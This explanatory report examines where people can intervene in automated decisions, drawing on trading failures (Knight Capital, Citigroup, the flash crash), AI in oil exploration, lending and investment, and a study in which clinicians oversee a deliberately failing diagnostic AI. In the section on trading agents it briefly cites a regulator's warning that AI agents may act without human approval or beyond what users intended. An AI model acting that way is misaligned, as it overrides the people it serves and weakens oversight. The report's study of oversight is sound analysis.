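Before the Knight accident, the firm had updated its router to join a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody checked his work, and no written procedure required a check. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

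The eighth server still held Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled an order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. The new programme reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on, so orders meant for the new programme would start Power Peg on the eighth server, and it would no longer stop when they were filled.

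Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the missed server before it could do any damage, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, the eighth server kept sending child orders for customer orders it had already filled. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind as trading increased. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

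Knight's technology staff then looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they took the often sensible step of going back to the previous version, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The previous version contained Power Peg, so more orders now set it off. By the time the router was stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million a minute of trading.

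Knight's staff had more than the two to ten minutes that Johnsen and Park give for an unfamiliar situation. They lacked information about where the trades were coming from and a rule for what to do without it. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, but it does not say who had the authority to do so that morning. Like the crew at Macondo, who looked for the fault with the well still open, Knight's staff tried to diagnose the problem before containing it. They did not need to know about Power Peg to see that the firm was accumulating billions of dollars of shares that nobody had ordered.

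### Citigroup: 711 warnings at once

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, explained its fine.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:54 | The trader enters 58 million as the number of units of an index instead of the dollar value, which creates a basket worth $444 billion |
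| 08:56 | A pop-up box lists 711 warnings, and the trader overrides all those that the system allows |
| 08:56:40 | The execution algorithm starts to handle the remaining orders, worth $189 billion, and 284 alerts about their size appear within six seconds |
| Over the next five minutes | An index of European shares falls to just over 4% below its previous close |
| 09:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position |
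| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the orders, with $1.4 billion already sold |
| 09:31 | A risk team emails the desk that should have been watching |

The trader did check the size of the basket. The field they looked at normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value. The check failed because the displayed figure was only the trader's own entry with a minus sign, so it could not reveal that the entry was in the wrong place.

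The pop-up box showed 18 of the 711 warnings at a time. Reading them all at two seconds each would have taken almost 24 minutes, but the trader could override them without scrolling. The most useful warning, about the value of the whole basket, read only that the system could not find the value because it lacked market data. A second box then correctly showed the total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

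By then, blocks that nobody could override had removed $248 billion of orders, and other controls later suspended another $163 billion. But the European system had no block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by the time of the accident. The FCA found that such a block would have prevented the whole incident, and Citigroup added it to the European system 11 days after the accident. Even this limit lets through a basket 69 times as large as the trader intended, so the firm still depends on somebody noticing smaller typing errors.

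The trader had time to notice because the execution algorithm was spreading the sale over the rest of the day. In nearly 14 minutes, it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion. An algorithm built to sell as fast as possible could have left much less to cancel.

The people monitoring the trades did not use that time. The usual team was on leave and had handed over to a desk that mainly watched orders from outside clients. While the alerts showed on their screens, the staff on this desk phoned other traders and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate risk team saw only eight of the 284 alerts because its software filtered out the rest. Its email arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and it followed up four hours later.

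The trader found the mistake by comparing the firm's position in the risk system with the one they expected. They expected a $1.075 billion position that would gain if share prices rose, but the system showed an $800 million position that would gain if prices fell, and it was growing quickly.

The trader had enough time and authority to intervene, since they could reject the basket before it went out and cancel the orders afterwards, but they lacked usable information. The true value was on display from the start, but it appeared among hundreds of warnings and next to a field with a wrong number. The error cost Citigroup $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the PRA, the UK's regulator of large banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

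### The flash crash: thirteen minutes and five seconds

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) studies trading in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. According to the official report by staff of the US securities and futures regulators (the SEC and CFTC), which the paper quotes, the market was already nervous when a mutual fund company started an algorithm at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion.

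The algorithm aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next, and if volume rose to 80,000, it would try to sell 7,200. Heavy trading can come from fast traders passing contracts to one another, so it does not mean that more buyers want to keep what they buy. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times as high as earlier in the day.

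By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and outstanding buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The fund's algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports.

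A five-second pause is too short for a person to work out why a market is falling. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, which brought buyers back. The company has an interest in that explanation, and a single recovery cannot prove it. Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening, because traders then have to return together instead of racing to get ahead of each other. A US advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might not be enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

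The fund's staff had authority over their own orders, and the 13 minutes before the pause gave them enough time to stop their algorithm. Their most important decision came earlier, when they let the algorithm ignore the price. Once the market was falling, they could see the price but not how other firms' programs were reacting to their sales. No trader had the authority to pause the whole market, which only the exchange's rule could do.

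Shares and funds kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many came from ordinary investors, some of whom had placed stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. An investor who tells her broker to sell if a share falls below $40 probably expects to get $39. Unless she also sets a minimum price, the broker may sell for whatever the next buyer offers, even $10. She made the decision herself, but did not foresee a market in which it would harm her.

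### Rules that turn judgement into limits

Regulators in the US and Europe require firms to make many of these decisions beforehand. The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

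Most of this rule had applied to Knight for over a year when Power Peg was reactivated. Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that it omitted any statement that the controls themselves complied. The review was close to nominal, because people completed the paperwork without examining the part of the system that later failed.

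Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend emergency drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not consider how it would stop erroneous orders from other systems. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule.

The European Union's technical standard is more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have:

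- limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages to an exchange
- a count of how often an algorithm has repeated a strategy, which disables the system at a set number until a designated person switches it back on
- alerts within five seconds of the relevant event
- a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all unfilled orders.

The repeat count brings a person back into the loop when an algorithm reaches the limit on repeats. Knight's router had no such count, and it made an average of almost 19,000 trades for each of 212 customer orders.

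Alerts cannot replace such blocks. At Knight's average rate, a firm would make about 7,400 trades in the five seconds allowed for an alert to appear, and more while somebody read it. The standard also requires both the trader and an independent risk team to monitor the algorithm, and requires the firm to test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

It also lets a firm override a block only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. At Citigroup, the trader who had made the mistake could dismiss hundreds of softer warnings without anyone else's approval.

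Firms also have to test algorithms before using them. The FCA's handbook requires tests to show that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, keeps working in stressed markets and can be switched off if necessary. Knight's new code would probably have passed such tests, since it worked on the seven servers that had it. To discover that the eighth server lacked the code, someone had to compare what was on the servers with what should have been there.

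Circuit breakers apply to the whole market. US exchanges stop trading in shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again if it falls 13%, unless the fall comes late in the day. If it falls 20%, they close until the next day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) examines the four trading halts of March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic. Fifteen minutes, unlike five seconds, gives a trader time to read the news, call a client and change an algorithm's limits.

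### When stopping does harm

A kill switch can leave a firm with an unfinished trade. Suppose an algorithm is buying $10 million of shares and selling $10 million of futures, so that a gain on one offsets a loss on the other. If a supervisor stops it after it has bought the shares but before it has sold the futures, and the market then falls 2%, the firm loses $200,000 that the futures would have offset. The EU standard therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage their remaining orders and positions after a shutdown.

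Like closing a well, stopping an algorithm that seems out of control is usually worth the risk of a false alarm. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs $300,000, a faulty algorithm loses $10 million a minute, and staff need three minutes to find out whether it is faulty. Waiting would cost $30 million if the algorithm is faulty, so staff should stop it at once if they think the chance of a fault is above about 1%.

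This calculation leaves out the effect on other traders. Some firms make money by constantly offering to buy and sell, and other traders rely on them to find a price. If many of these firms shut down their algorithms while prices are falling, sellers have to accept worse prices, which may trigger more kill switches. The EU standard requires that a firm be able to shut down its algorithm without creating disorderly trading, but fifty firms withdrawing at once may create disorder even if each withdrawal would be harmless on its own.

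Halting the market has problems too, because prices can keep falling once trading resumes. On 24 August 2015, the E-mini fell to its 5% limit before the share market opened, and the exchange paused it from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 then opened 5.2% below its previous close and was down 7.8% by 9:35, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility* (2015). The pause may still have slowed the fall.

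Economists at the SEC found that exchange-traded funds with more trading pauses that day also had wider gaps between buyers' and sellers' offer prices. Pauses may have widened the gaps, since a fund is hard to price when trading in it keeps stopping. But the funds in the most trouble would have had more pauses and wider gaps even if pauses had no effect on the gaps, so this is weak evidence against pauses.

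Cancelling trades afterwards can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled trades that were at least 60% away from earlier prices. If a trader had bought a share at $10 and resold it at $35, the exchange might cancel the purchase but not the sale. The trader would then have to buy the share again at $40 to deliver it. CME Group called for uniform standards, set in advance, for cancelling such trades. These would at least let traders know which trades they could rely on.

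### AI agents and firms that act alike

Language-model agents can read news and company accounts, choose a trade and send the order. They take seconds or minutes, far longer than a high-speed trading program, so a person could approve each parent order. The reviewer would need to check the agent's sources as well as its summary. If the agent confuses two companies with similar names and sells $5 million of the wrong company's shares, the order breaks no limit on price or size, so the market access rule's automatic controls would probably let it through.

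FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, warns in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, that such agents may act without human approval or beyond what the user intended, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop and how to restrict what an agent can do. This resembles the existing approach to trading algorithms but puts more emphasis on recording why the system acted.

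A harder problem arises if many firms use similar models. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that common models and data could make firms' trading more correlated. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee gave a similar warning in April 2025, adding that firms might then act alike under stress and amplify a shock. Neither body measured how similarly firms' models trade.

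Suppose 50 firms use models that produce the same result from a piece of bad news, and each firm sells $40 million of futures, within its $50 million limit. Together they sell $2 billion, slightly more than the fund's algorithm sold in the 13 minutes before the pause in 2010. Each supervisor sees a falling price and a plausible order within its limit. She cannot see the other firms' orders before they trade, or tell from the price whether those firms have the same reason to sell. If she stops her algorithm, she removes 2% of the selling, and her firm may have to sell later at a worse price.

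Dissimilar programs can also cause trouble together. Kirilenko and colleagues describe the flash crash as a cascade set off by unrelated algorithms in different parts of the market. They could study it because they had records identifying the account behind every E-mini trade. An exchange or regulator with such records can see when 50 accounts are selling at once, which no single firm can. But the records do not show which model each firm used, so a regulator would have to ask the firms whether they shared one, preferably before a crash.

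## Where can a human intervene before money goes into a well, a loan or a portfolio?

An oil company usually has months to decide whether to drill an exploration well. A bank can take days over a business loan, and an investment committee can put off a purchase until its next meeting. These people have much more time than a driller facing a kick or a trader watching a runaway algorithm, but they can't know for certain whether there is oil underground, how the borrower will do over the next two years or what share prices will be next year. They may therefore study an AI system's estimate for weeks and still not know whether it is right.

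### Reading the rock

Survey crews look for oil and gas by sending sound into the ground and recording the echoes from layers of rock. Computers turn the echoes into a seismic image, and interpreters use it to trace the layers and the faults, where rock has broken and moved. They are looking for a trap, an arrangement of rock in which oil or gas could have collected beneath a layer that seals it in. A place that may contain a trap is called a prospect.

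AI can do part of the tracing. In *FaultSeg3D*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on 200 artificial seismic images containing faults they had placed themselves, then used it to mark faults in real surveys. Other software combines such tracings with results from earlier wells to estimate each prospect's chance of success and rank the prospects. Language models can search old well reports for similar rock. In Whitfield's *Generative and agentic AI solutions unlock new insights for drilling*, the founder of a company that develops such software warns that its output can look impressive but be very inaccurate if the user lacks deep expertise.

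Even experienced geoscientists may misread seismic data. For *What do you think this is?* (2007), Bond, Gibbs and colleagues built a geological model on a computer, turned it into a seismic image and collected interpretations from 412 geoscientists. They knew the right answer because they had built the model. The rock had first slipped down along a fault as the crust stretched, and later pressure had pushed it back up. Only 21% of participants recognised both movements. The most common interpretation, at 26%, was that the rock had only been squeezed. Among participants with more than 15 years' experience, 76% were wrong, the same share as among students.

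The test was harder than real work because participants had a single printed image and almost no other information. Bond and colleagues classified 32% of the answers as unclear, and these count as wrong. About 31% of the clear answers were right. Several other interpretations were geologically sound, so a committee can receive a careful interpretation that fits the data and is still wrong.

A vote among the interpreters would have picked a wrong answer, because more of them chose squeezing than the right one. A program trained on interpreters' past work might learn to favour the same mistake, and its agreement with the company's geologists would then be weak evidence. A better check is to undo the proposed movements step by step and see whether the layers return to a plausible starting position. Participants in the experiment did not have to test their interpretations this way or produce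 a second one.

### Testing the probability

Suppose a successful well is worth $400 million after costs and a dry hole costs $100 million. The expected value of drilling depends on the chance of success:

30% chance: 0.30 × $400 million − 0.70 × $100 million = $50 million

20% chance: 0.20 × $400 million − 0.80 × $100 million = $0

Each percentage point is worth $5 million, so the reviewer's main task is to test the probability. A common method is to multiply the chances that each necessary condition holds. If the chance is 90% that oil formed nearby, 80% that there is porous rock to hold it, 60% that the trap formed in time and 70% that the seal has held, the overall chance is about 30%. If the reviewer finds that the trap may have formed too late and lowers that figure from 60% to 40%, the overall chance falls to about 20% and the expected profit disappears.

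She may also find that the 30% is an average of two possibilities. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that the geologists have interpreted the structure correctly. The well's chance of success is 40% if they are right and 10% if they are wrong. On average, drilling would make $100 million in the first case and lose $50 million in the second. A study that settled the question beforehand would let the company drill only in the first case, raising the expected value from $50 million to about $67 million. The company should therefore be willing to pay up to about $17 million for the study and wait for the result before drilling.

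Ranking prospects introduces another error, since those at the top are there partly because the program overestimated their chances. Suppose 100 prospects all have a 20% chance of success, but the program's estimates are spread evenly between 10% and 30%. The top ten will have estimates of about 28% to 30%. The company will expect to make roughly $45 million from each but will break even on average. A reviewer who examines only the top ten files may miss this, so she should also ask how many prospects the program compared and how accurate its past estimates were.

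In look-backs, companies compare what they predicted before committing the money with what they found. *Production Forecasting* (Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, 2020) compared the forecasts oil companies made when they decided to develop fields off Norway with what the fields later produced. The forecasts were too high on average and too confident. This evidence concerns how much oil known fields will produce, not the chance of finding oil, but a prospect's value depends on both. If a success is worth $300 million instead of $400 million, a well with a 30% chance of success is worth only $20 million.

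Checking a probability takes many wells. If a company drills ten wells, each with a real 20% chance of success, there is a 32% chance that three or more will succeed, which would seem to confirm a forecast of 30%. It would need about 120 wells to tell 20% from 30% reliably. In a look-back, the company also can't check the prospects it refused, unless somebody else drilled them.

### Where a committee can still refuse

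An exploration project usually passes through several approvals, although companies name and order them differently.

| Approval | What the committee can refuse | What it has already spent or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bid for a licence | The whole area | The cost of early studies |
| New seismic survey | More spending on the area | The licence, and any work promised to the government |
| Technical review | The estimated chance of success and volume of oil | The survey |
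| Approval of the well | The cost of drilling | The survey and studies, and sometimes a rig booking |
| Start of drilling | The rest of the well's budget | Much of the rig and equipment cost |
| Development after a discovery | The wells and platforms needed for production | The exploration well |

The technical review is the best time to challenge an AI system's estimate, because the committee can still ask for a second interpretation at little cost. Oil companies often share a licence, so a partner's geologists may provide one. Their work is more useful if they do it before seeing the AI system's ranking.

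The order of approvals also matters, because signing a contract first can take away much of a committee's power to refuse a well. Suppose the company signs a rig contract before the committee approves the well, and has to pay $40 million even if it cancels. Drilling now makes sense if the chance of success is above 12%, compared with 20% before the contract. The committee might therefore be right to approve a well that it would have refused a month earlier.

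### How a score becomes a loan decision

A credit score reflects the estimated chance that a borrower will fail to repay, based on records such as past payments and existing debts. The lender decides what to do with each score. Suppose a bank earns $800 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses $5,000 if the borrower defaults. It breaks even when the chance of default is 800 ÷ 5,800, or about 14%. It might approve applicants below 10% automatically, refuse those above 18% and send the rest to a loan officer.

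The loan officer decides individual cases, but the manager who chooses the cut-offs affects far more people. If the bank has 100,000 applicants a year and 15% fall between the cut-offs, officers see 15,000. The other 85,000 get an answer without anyone reading their file. An applicant the system refuses because of an error in their record may have to complain to reach a person.

Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union affect who must offer that applicant a human review and an explanation. Both concern the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions the person has explicitly consented to. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side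 and contest the decision.

In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's answer had counted as the decision, the applicant could have been unable to get an explanation of the score, because the agency would have had no duty to give one and the lender might not have known how the score was calculated.

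The ruling makes it harder to avoid these duties through nominal review. If a loan officer signs off on whatever the score suggests, the lender still draws strongly on it. But the court did not say how often, or on what grounds, a lender has to depart from scores before it no longer draws strongly on them.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated check rated her too great a risk. In Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to her data. A complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the agency claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give that part to the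 data protection authority or court, which weighs the agency's interests against the customer's.

Telling a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision can expose an error that the lender would not find. If he learns that he would have passed with a recorded income of €2,400 a month instead of €1,400, he may notice that somebody mistyped his salary. If he complains, the loan officer can check the figure against a payslip.

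### Do lenders improve on the score?

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a company that supplied machine-generated credit scores to a large group of lenders. They added a slider to the company's software that let a randomly chosen half of the lenders adjust scores using their own judgement. The lenders made credit decisions every month, so the researchers could follow the lenders over time.

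According to the summary in *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021), late payments fell further and sales orders were bigger after lenders used the slider to depart from the model's recommended credit limit. This suggests that they had information about their customers that the model lacked. Lenders got the slider at random but chose when to use it, so the gains may not apply to cases they left alone. A rule requiring them to adjust every tenth score could have made decisions worse.

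Human judgement did less well in an experiment on car loans. *Rise of the Machines* compared human underwriters, who decide whether and on what terms to lend, with an algorithm doing the same job. The algorithm's loans had 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates. People and the algorithm performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was larger near cut-offs where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

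Costello and colleagues let people adjust a machine's score, while the car-loan experiment replaced people with a machine. A machine may therefore beat a person working alone, and the person may still be able to improve on the machine in selected cases. But the car-loan result is a warning to banks that send borderline applicants to a loan officer because they assume people are better at hard cases. An officer with no extra information may do worst on those cases.

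*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they used soft information, meaning knowledge that does not appear in standard financial records, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's. According to slides from a *Discussion* of the study, the officers' written comments covered topics such as business prospects, family support and explanations for a lawsuit or a gap in cash flow. For example, an officer who knows that a shop's income fell because roadworks closed the street for two months has a reason to overrule the model.

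Encouraging loan officers to question the AI also seems to help. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026). Together, these studies support sending a person the cases where she can find out something new. A bank could refer an applicant whose records are incomplete or whose circumstances have just changed, even if the score is well above or below the cut-off.

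To check its refusals, the bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally turn down. If it lends to 200 of them and 20% default, the test would cost about $72,000, using the profits and losses above. If only 8% default, the bank has been turning away profitable customers, which rereading their files would not have shown.

### What an investment committee can examine

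An AI system may propose individual investments for a committee to approve, or the committee may approve a strategy and let the system choose investments within it. The committee can check a company's accounts and ask what would make a proposed purchase fail, but to approve a strategy it has to judge a method that the system may use to make thousands of choices the committee will never see.

The main evidence for a strategy is often a backtest, a calculation of what it would have earned in the past. If an AI system tries 1,000 worthless strategies and the test lets through one in 20 of them, about 50 will pass, and the committee may see an impressive record for the best one. The committee should ask how many strategies the system tried and insist on a test with data that wasn't used to choose among them.

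Language models make backtests less reliable. If a model was trained on news articles published up to 2025, those articles may show which companies did well in 2021, so the model's success at picking shares for that year proves little. The committee can ask for results from after the model's training ended, though this may leave only a few months of evidence.

The committee can also look for risks that the holdings share. A portfolio of 40 companies may seem varied, but if 30 of them borrow heavily, a rise in interest rates could hurt all 30 at once. The committee can set limits on these shared risks before the system invests, much as a trading firm limits order sizes.

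Returns after launch are slow to show whether a strategy works. Suppose a strategy beats the market by 2% a year on average, but its yearly results typically vary by four percentage points around that average. It has a 31% chance of falling behind the market in its first year, compared with 50% for a worthless strategy. It would take about 16 years for the average gain to stand out clearly from luck. A committee can limit losses by starting with $10 million of a $500 million fund. A 30% loss would then cost $3 million instead of $150 million, but the committee would still need about 16 years of results to tell whether the strategy works.

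Sometimes the person overseeing the AI mainly influences the customer. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study conducted with a large European savings bank, compared investment advice from AI alone with advice on which a human banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, and customers followed the joint advice more often, especially for riskier investments. The paper attributes this mainly to the emotional appeal of human involvement, rather than to a belief that the advice was better. That worked out well for these customers, but a banker who approved bad advice without checking it might also make customers more likely to follow it.

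Financial firms still give AI little authority over decisions to commit money. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% had given them broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Fewer than 10% were using or planning to use agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or start payments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed findings come from 105 firms and do not describe the whole sector.

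The same survey suggests that many firms would struggle to examine the AI systems they use. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms consider most important. *Three Concerns About AI Trading* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Phoenix Finance, reports that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such systems and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. A committee at such a firm may have little basis for rejecting a strategy, even if it has the authority to do so.

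### What supervisors expect

US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the possible financial harm from using models, including harm from a sound model used for the wrong purpose. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis of a model by experts with enough independence and influence to bring about changes. It also recommends that banks compare a model's outputs with what later happened, and it applies the same principles to models they buy.

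The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, although regulators can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call new and rapidly evolving. It therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that reads an applicant's documents and recommends a loan. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, withdrew its separate 1997 guidance on credit scoring at the same time. The regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use generative and agentic AI.

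British regulators rely largely on existing rules. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several firms at meetings in late 2025 described the Bank's supervisory statement on model risk as pragmatic. But several also thought that the usual way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, would not work for increasingly complex AI. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits. That would suit a committee that can't follow how a model reaches its results, provided somebody compares those results with real outcomes.

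The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026. They include "meaningful human oversight, rather than treating it as a box-ticking exercise", in the words of the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Some firms had deployed AI before deciding who could challenge its decisions, so staff had no clear way to raise problems. The examples create no new regulatory expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA is also working on a framework for AI agents that covers how much authority a customer or firm can delegate to them, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

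The Monetary Authority of Singapore takes a broader approach. Its October 2026 guidelines cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, as Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records. Boards and senior managers must oversee the risks, and firms remain responsible for AI they buy. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that credit decisions call for stricter controls and that firms should consider how much autonomy a system has. The guidelines take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028. In 2027, the authority will consult on further guidance for agents, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

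### Comparing the three decisions

The numbers of decisions below are rough examples, since workloads differ widely between organisations.

| | Exploration well | Loan | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people reverse the decision? | No, once they have drilled | Rarely, though the bank may be able to sell the loan | Within days for most listed shares, but perhaps not for years for private companies |
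| How soon does an error show? | Weeks or months for a dry hole | Months or years for a default | Often years, because luck hides poor choices |
| What may never show? | Oil in a prospect that nobody drilled | Repayment by an applicant whom every lender refused | Whether a successful strategy was good or lucky |
| How many decisions does a reviewer make? | About 20 a year | About 4,000 a year | A few strategies a year, each with hundreds or thousands of purchases |

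A loan officer who handles 4,000 applications a year and overrides the model on 5% of them produces 200 overrides. If half of those approve loans the model would have refused, the bank can compare their repayments with the model's forecasts within a year or two. An exploration committee that approves ten wells a year would need about 12 years to tell whether wells it gave a 30% chance of success really had a 20% chance, and by then both the software and the geologists may have changed. The committee has to find errors before drilling, so it has more reason to pay for a second interpretation of each prospect than a bank has to pay for a second review of each loan.

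## How well do clinicians catch wrong advice from AI?

Researchers usually measure how often doctors catch an AI system's errors by planting errors in its advice, because in an ordinary clinic a tumour that both the AI and the doctor missed may go undiscovered for years.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers call them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents still working under supervision and only 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers told all the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but had edited its answers so that they got worse with each set of ten recordings.

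| Recordings | AI correct | Participants correct with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11 to 20 | 60% | More than 60%, but fewer than without help |
| 21 to 30 | 50% | More than 50%, but fewer than without help |
| 31 to 40 | 0% | 58% |

Half the recordings in each set were normal, so guessing would get about 50% right. By the last set, the participants were doing little better than that. They had an extra clue in that set, because the on-screen picture of the sound came from a different recording. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

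Schlicker and colleagues propose defining oversight as successful either when a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone or when they do no worse than the person alone. In the first set, the participants would have scored 90% by copying the AI, but in the other three sets they would have done better without it.

Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. In an earlier experiment, this kind of procedure made people follow wrong advice less often, but it did not help here. In the last set, those who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap may be due to chance.

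The people who judged first also recorded what they thought before the AI influenced them. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, even though they had become less confident in them. Their final scores therefore fell because they gave up correct answers of their own. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves instead of the AI because they had heard it was 96% accurate.

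Deferring to the AI was reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of recordings correctly on her own, the AI really is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right eight times out of nine, so she should usually defer to it.

A clinician who isn't told the right answers can detect a failing AI only by noticing that she disagrees with it more often. She would disagree with an AI on about three recordings in ten if it is right 90% of the time, on four or five if it is right 60% of the time, and on seven or eight if it is always wrong. Nobody could reliably notice the difference between the first two in ten recordings. An AI that is always wrong is much easier to notice, yet most participants still reported nothing.

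A hospital that compared doctors' first answers with the AI's across 1,000 recordings would see disagreements rise from about 300 to 450. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect such a failure than a doctor treating patients under time pressure.

### Errors prevented and errors caused

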